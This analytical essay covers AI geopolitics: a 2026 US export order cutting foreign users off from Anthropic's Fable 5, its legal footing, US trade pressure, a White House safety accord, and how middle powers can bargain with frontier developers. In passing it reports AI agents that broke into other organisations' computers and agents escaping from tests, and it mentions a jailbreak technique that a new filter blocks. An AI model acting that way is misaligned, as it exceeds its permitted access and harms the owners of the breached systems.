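The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

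The letter cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A provision of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly because it concerns only a short list of countries, while the order applied worldwide, including to nurses in Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that worry.

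A more basic objection to both grounds is that it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported when someone abroad uses Fable 5. If a paralegal in Toronto asks the model a question, the question travels to a server, the model runs there, and text comes back. The weights never move, and the paralegal never sees them.

BIS had taken the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website at the end of June. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to settle doubts about BIS's authority over remote use. Those doubts also apply to the November rule on renting chips.

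The government had some possible answers:

- A user can distil a model by collecting its answers, so access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct some of the source code from it.
- Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something the regulations cover, such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But the letter named the models and did not refer to particular answers.
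- The weights themselves are probably technology, so the government could stop Anthropic from giving them to foreign employees. This is its best argument, and it covers almost none of the people who lost access.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. This argument seems weaker, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them had a copy. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the software.

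Anthropic had not gone to court over the order when one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which another statute protects from such controls. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little to cancel, and the legal question is probably still open.

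The order was powerful in practice despite being legally weak. Wilfully breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic's executives live in the United States. Each foreign customer who logged in might have counted as another violation. In the terms used earlier, *p* × *L* was very large, and the company had only hours to decide, while a lawsuit would have taken months.

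### What Washington obtained, and what it cost

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a large allocation of computing power.

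Some of this extended work already under way for nearly two years, so the order wasn't responsible for all of it. Even so, no host government has obtained as much from a frontier developer in so short a time. The promises about early access and joint research were made only to Washington. Foreign users benefit from the new filter, but their governments have no right to test it.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that developers are sovereign, though they still have some power. By switching the models off for Americans too, Anthropic shifted much of the burden onto American voters and businesses. Reddie suggests the shutdown may have served a political purpose, though the company's explanation that it couldn't sort its users is also plausible. A long ban would have hurt confidence in the whole American industry, which gave officials a reason to settle.

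Companies had also influenced the rules just before the order. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for government testing 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, and lobbying shortened it.

Anthropic had refused its government before, when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", although according to Segal its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. The government was not fully in control, because it relied on the supplier it was punishing. But Anthropic had to go to court to defend its position, which a sovereign generally would not have to do.

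After June, the US government did not always need an order to limit who could use a model. At its request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and told officials who they were. RUSI notes that the threshold for the new government preview is classified, whereas the EU AI Office's legal powers to demand access are public. The framework was still confidential in September, when a group of organisations asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A foreign government therefore can't look up the criteria to find out whether its banks will get a model on the day of release.

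European leaders had an early chance to object to the order at the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, where they met President Trump and several developers, but according to RUSI they did not discuss it. Talk of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries access to the most capable models, worried those who expected to be left out.

The order also damaged the US effort to sell AI to its allies. In February, at a summit in India, the US delegation had rejected global governance of AI and offered allies "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, Indian companies lost access to Fable 5 in a single evening. Woodward and Rogoyski call access to frontier models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw without regard to alliances. They note that customers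 had no contractual remedy, and recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access.

### Trade and visa threats on the developers' behalf

The US government, which cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers, also defends American technology companies against foreign regulators. It has mostly done this with tariffs and visas, which are unrelated to AI but matter a great deal to the countries they affect.

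In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations affecting American companies. In May the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who, in its view, censored Americans or pressed American platforms to remove posts. In August Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that had digital taxes or regulations, so a country that regulated one American company could lose access to another's chips.

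Canada was about to collect a 3 percent tax on the local revenue of large digital companies when Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025. It dropped the tax two days later. Brazil did not give in when Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on its goods in July, citing both the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social networks. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and the country passed a new law on protecting children online the same month. In November the United States exempted Brazilian coffee and beef from the tariff.

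The different outcomes fit Hirschman's argument that a country gains power over those that depend on its trade. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, while Brazil sends about an eighth. The demands also differed, since a government can drop a tax much more easily than it can stop a criminal trial.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's network X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Within two weeks the US trade office threatened restrictions on European service companies and listed several by name, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week after that, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the platform law.

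These threats add a term to the host state's calculation. Let *j* be the chance that the home government retaliates and *Z* what the retaliation would cost. The host's threat against the developer is credible only if

*B* > *K* + *j* × *Z*

Suppose a regulator expects to gain $2 billion from making a developer change a practice and would lose $300 million by imposing the penalty. It should go ahead. If the penalty also brings a 5 percent chance of tariffs costing $40 billion, the expected loss rises to $2.3 billion and the regulator should hold back. Even an unlikely tariff threat can outweigh the expected gain from an AI case because tariffs cover so much trade.

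The effect on the EU's AI rules has been smaller than this might suggest. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code that July, although critics thought successive drafts had become milder.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered relief on steel tariffs if the EU loosened its digital rules. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but large European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for one, and the technical standards were late. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on frontier models.

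The visa bans also did not stop the Commission from opening a case about Grok a month later, or from sending its binding questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But asking questions demands little of the EU and gives Washington little to retaliate against. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much better test of whether American pressure deters the Commission. Retaliation would also be harder to justify than in the X case, because the Commission is asking about agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and American authorities are investigating the same companies.

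The United States has also used international agreements to influence AI policy abroad. In 2026 every G20 member, including China, endorsed the US-backed Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to regulate AI lightly and avoid creating new agencies for it. The principles are not binding, but a ministry that opposes a new AI regulator can now cite its own government's endorsement.

### What the White House accord offers other governments

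On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an outside auditor and to make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing problems. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and calls for controls to stop models from getting into other people's systems.

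Foreign governments have no formal role in this process. The auditors report to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A regulator in Seoul therefore could not easily compare two companies' results even if it saw them. The published commitments cover how safely a company builds its models, and do not protect a foreign customer from another order like the one in June.

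Other countries may still benefit. If the controls work, fewer agents will escape from tests and reach systems abroad. The audits will also produce documents, which the European Commission could demand under the AI Act, though the British institute could only ask for them.

The accord allows that its steps may become law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for one another, an example of what Stopford and Strange call diplomacy between firms, with the home government as host. Those standards could reach other countries through the companies' products without any foreign regulator helping to write them.

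## What countries without a frontier developer can offer or withhold

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer they can give orders to, and the White House accord gave them no part in supervising American developers. But many control something developers need, such as electricity, chipmaking machines, memory chips, money or customers. How much they can get in return depends partly on when they ask.

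### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that deals between foreign investors and host governments tend to turn against the investor, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company builds, it can choose between several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the investor's assets become hostages and the government gains the stronger bargaining position.

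The evidence for the pattern is strong in mining and oil but weaker elsewhere. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms the subsidiaries got, but those terms did not inevitably worsen with time, probably because a factory keeps needing new designs and parts from its parent company.

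An AI data centre is more like the factory. The building and the power connection can last for decades, but the chips age quickly. Suppose a $30 billion data centre contains $20 billion of chips and servers, which lose half their value every two years. A government that seizes it on the first day gets $20 billion of hardware. If it waits four years, it gets hardware worth $5 billion, plus a building that is little use for frontier AI without new chips. The host's leverage is therefore greatest just after a delivery of chips and declines until the next one.

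Seizing the hardware would not secure access to the model either. The developer could close the country's accounts remotely and serve its other customers from elsewhere. The servers would hold the weights of any model running at the site, but the weights would probably be encrypted.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would get the computing power.

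The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Sources said that in return it might be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

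The UAE's promise to invest in America partly reverses the roles in Vernon's theory. The UAE becomes a foreign investor with immovable assets in the United States, so Washington also has assets it can use as leverage.

The US government also decides who can buy the next generation of chips. A July 2026 BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Emirati government and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, access to advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, have the same access only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply for approval.

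The rule does not define "American company". The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it might require a company to move its headquarters, take an American parent or change its shareholders (*A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026). G42 therefore faces a new negotiation while it brings the first phase into use. Saudi Arabia's position is weaker still, because Washington can revoke its licence for a specific product or user.

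The UAE's main asset is electricity that it can deliver quickly, because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used 3, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, almost three times that amount. The full five-gigawatt campus would use about 44, equal to a quarter of the national total, so the UAE has to build new power stations for it.

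War has made the sites less attractive. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's military named the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target in a video. Reuters reported in September that officials were likely to spread the later phases across the country and put some facilities underground. This will cost more because each extra site needs its own grid connection, and it may make the campus less useful for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

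In late October it was unclear how far work on the first 200 megawatts of the UAE's AI campus, due in 2026, had progressed. G42 said it was going as planned. The Emirati ambassador in Washington had told an audience in May, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That may reassure American officials, but they can also infer from it that the UAE has no alternative supplier in mind.

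### Two British projects

OpenAI's agreement in Britain never reached the stage at which Vernon expected the host country to gain power. OpenAI, Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025. OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* noted.

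OpenAI paused the Stargate UK project in April 2026. It told ITPro that it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). There were no planning applications or construction work at the one site the partners had named, so OpenAI gave up very little by stopping.

The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. In late March the British government had backed away from letting developers train freely on copyrighted works. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press for clearer support, though OpenAI was also preparing to go public and facing higher building costs. A Liberal Democrat peer called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since other European countries had similar copyright disputes.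 Energy prices seem the better explanation, but a developer that has built nothing can benefit from raising both complaints.

A country can use electricity in a negotiation only if it can supply it once the other side agrees. In October, Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex. The site could not get grid power until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Microsoft had been its only publicly announced customer, according to Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026). The British government wanted the project, so the delay gained it nothing.

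### What these states control

| Asset | Who controls it | How a state could withhold it | Main cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity | Planners, grid operators and utilities | Refuse permits or connections | Lost investment and tax revenue |
| Lithography machines | ASML, under Dutch export law | Refuse or delay export licences | ASML's sales, a worldwide chip shortage and retaliation |
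| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly Samsung and SK Hynix, under South Korean law | Refuse or delay export licences | A large part of South Korea's exports, and retaliation |
| Public procurement | Ministries and other public bodies | Exclude developers that refuse conditions | Worse or dearer tools for public services |
| Capital | Sovereign wealth funds and other investors | Stay out of the next funding round | Missed profits |
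| Joint demand | Many governments and private buyers | Buy only on common terms | Delay, and pressure on individual members |

Threatening to withhold data centre sites gives most American allies little leverage because they host so little computing power. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. The Carnegie Endowment found no major AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. These countries could get more leverage from offering new sites. American projects wait years for grid connections, so an ally that could connect a site in 12 months would have something valuable to offer.

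The Dutch company ASML has no competitor in the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch government could stop its exports, but factories that already have the machines would keep making chips, so the shortage would grow slowly. A ban on memory exports would probably take effect sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory. Either ban would reach American developers only through Taiwanese factories or Nvidia, and it would hurt customers everywhere, including in the country that imposed it.

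Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues against using these inputs as pressure because that would invite a confrontation with the United States. Washington could add conditions to chip licences, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties as leverage. Some of the equipment also contains American technology, which gives the United States a legal claim over it.

Another difficulty is that a supplier may be able to make the threat only once before its customers look for other suppliers, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop. American chip controls involve the same trade-off. A supplier therefore has reason to save the threat for something as serious as a long cut-off from frontier models.

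Procurement is much easier to use, since a government needs nobody's permission to choose its suppliers. But a single contract rarely matters to a frontier developer. A country that spent $500 million a year on OpenAI's products would account for 1 percent of the company's annualised revenue. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea open their public contracts to each other's companies, starting with hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. This would help build alternatives to American suppliers, but it would take years.

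Gulf funds' investments in AI developers show the limits of capital as a source of leverage. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic in February 2026. But when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, no Gulf investor held the 5 percent that would have required disclosure, according to EnterpriseAM. At the valuation existing investors expected, a 5 percent stake would be worth at least $75 billion. MGX would also lose money by harming a company it partly owns. It had its best chance to ask for something before it invested, whereas the host government Vernon described gains leverage after a foreign company has invested.

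By buying jointly, a group of countries would form a market large enough to influence developers, but the members have to keep to the agreement. Suppose seven governments agree to buy only from developers that guarantee access, and each has a 90 percent chance of turning down a better private offer from Washington. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all seven turn it down is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

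Washington has reasons to make such offers. Its Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. A draft State Department letter, reported in August but not confirmed as sent, said signatories could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter seemed mainly aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that it never named China and could apply to a project among allies.

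### Contracts, strategies and domestic rules

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers can do little by regulating frontier developers from outside and should instead become partners those developers need. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns that governments are tempted to protect weaker national developers by burdening foreign AI with regulation, which leaves domestic businesses with worse tools. He recommends that governments negotiate long-term agreements with several developers to buy frontier AI, covering both government use and the terms for private companies.

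These agreements would address three risks. A developer may raise its prices, so buyers should be able to switch between models. It may ration supply when computing power is scarce, so buyers should spread their use over data centres in several countries. It may also cut a country off altogether, which Leicht considers a last resort that would ruin the exporting country's reputation. No contract can rule that out, but secure local data centres and a friendly developer just behind the frontier would limit the damage.

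Leicht also favours dealing with companies directly, because treaties with Washington can collapse over unrelated disputes. A country would host data centres for American developers and ask in return for access to any model they sell in the United States. If the US government later tried to restrict that access, the companies would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers a wider choice of strategies:

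- Specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done. This requires large investments and a good guess about what AI will need in ten years.
- Align with the United States or China, as the UAE has. This brings fast access to the best technology but leaves the country exposed if its partner's priorities change.
- Share infrastructure, rules and purchasing with other countries, as the EU does. Members are harder to isolate, but they have to agree.
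- Hedge by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does. This needs skilled staff and can make every supplier suspicious.

The paper describes the UAE as a valued partner that negotiated from strength. The July rule partly supports this, since few countries have such broad access to chips, but the expiry date for G42 shows that Washington kept control. Chatham House advises countries that align to specify in writing when either side may suspend the agreement. Such terms would be most useful to the countries least able to retaliate.

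Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions, defend domestic rule-making. The evidence supports them on what rules can change inside a country. South Korea got DeepSeek to change where it sent users' data, and bank supervisors can require tests without the developer's help. There is much less evidence that rules in a middle power outside the EU have changed how a frontier model is trained, which supports Leicht. Brookings takes a position between the two. It accepts that access to the European market has changed American companies' behaviour, but describes regulation without independent capability as managing dependence.

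Rules and contracts can also reinforce each other. A ministry that has decided which safety tests a hospital's AI must pass can write those tests into a purchase agreement, which gives a developer that wants the contract a reason to provide the results.

### The June shutdown as a test of Leicht's claim

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers in June 2026, but it cut them off within hours of the American order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. They conclude that a government can override a developer's commercial interests even though foreign sales make a withdrawal expensive.

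Two weeks into the shutdown, Washington exempted some American organisations but no allied banks or governments, whatever Anthropic had said in private. This is evidence against relying on companies to prevent a cut-off, but it does not refute Leicht's argument. Commercial pressure may have helped to end the controls so soon. Anthropic is also not known to have had the kind of agreement Leicht proposes, under which a developer that loses access to a country's customers also loses access to that country's data centres.

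Suppose a developer ran 15 percent of its service from data centers in Norway and Japan, under contracts that would end if it stopped serving those countries. A U.S. order to cut off foreign users would then also reduce the capacity available to American customers. That would give Washington more reason not to issue the order and the developer a better argument for an exemption. But the developer would still have no lawful way to disobey, and Washington could threaten to stop chip exports to the two countries.

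Ramamurti (2001) argued in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’* that home and host governments negotiate the rules within which companies and host governments bargain. The June order fits this argument well. Woodward and Rogoyski accordingly want governments to negotiate with Washington for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation. But the Stanford FSI memo notes that many countries no longer trust American assurances, which makes those assurances worth less than mutual leverage. A country with nothing the United States wants may struggle to obtain any assurances at all.

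### Fallbacks and their cost

A fallback reduces what a country loses in a dispute, whether it is threatening a developer or facing a cut-off. In the earlier invented example, the threat of a ban failed because a ban would have cost the country $600 million, twice what compliance was worth. If a local system could do 60 percent of the model's work, the loss would fall to $240 million, less than compliance was worth, and the threat would become credible again. The country would not have to use the fallback to make the threat credible, as long as the developer believed the fallback worked.

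Woodward and Rogoyski think training frontier models is out of reach for countries that start with little capability. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and they cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. They consider the following affordable:

| Capability | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
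| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work and staff | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the large developers |
| Testing and training of specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or operate a model |

The first estimate looks reasonable for a modest service. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, one group would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million and fifty groups $100 million to $160 million. Fifty groups might serve a government and its hospitals, but not a whole economy.

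They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different home states, plus an open-weight model on domestic servers. Operators of critical services should regularly practise switching between them. An untested fallback may fail when a country needs it, and a developer that knows this has less reason to give way.

Countries can share the cost by pooling computing power. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Seven centres with the planned 100,000 or so chips each would have about 700,000 in total. Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need around 3 million chips and $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model, and doubts they will do it. The gigafactories could still run existing models for many European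 users.

Pooled data centres still depend on American chips, but if Washington stops exports, the chips already in Europe keep working while they age. A closed model offers no such delay, because the service can end the same day if Washington orders the developer to withdraw it. A stock of chips is therefore more useful in a short dispute than in one that lasts five years.

A guaranteed-access contract could help with a short dispute too. The developer can't promise to disobey its home government, but it could promise refunds, help with moving to another model and, where the law allows, a notice period. Even 90 days' notice would have let foreign customers avoid the whole June interruption. The US government controls the timing, so a promise of notice from it would be worth more.

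### The new dependence on Chinese models

Open-weight models make these fallbacks affordable, and the most capable ones are Chinese. A country that uses them is less exposed to the US government but more exposed to the Chinese government, and it has to do its own safety work.

The US government may try to control this fallback too. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing for 179 startup founders and member companies objected, as did a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, which argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski say OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to officials that week, and warn that a dependent country could end up subject to American decisions for both its closed models and its open alternative.

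The startups' letter distinguished between using a model that a Chinese company operates remotely and running downloaded weights. The remote operator can see what users send and can cut them off, whereas a hospital that runs the weights on its own servers avoids both problems. But most organisations will use a model the size of Kimi K3 through a cloud company, even though the weights are public. If that company is American, the US government could order it to remove the model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough hardware to run them.

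Stored weights don't improve. If a country saved a model that was five months behind the frontier in July 2026 and Beijing allowed no further releases, the copy would be 17 months behind by July 2027. It could still summarise documents or help with routine security work, but it would be a poor defence against attackers with newer models. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback. But Mistral's models are also behind the frontier, and Brookings notes that the company increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.
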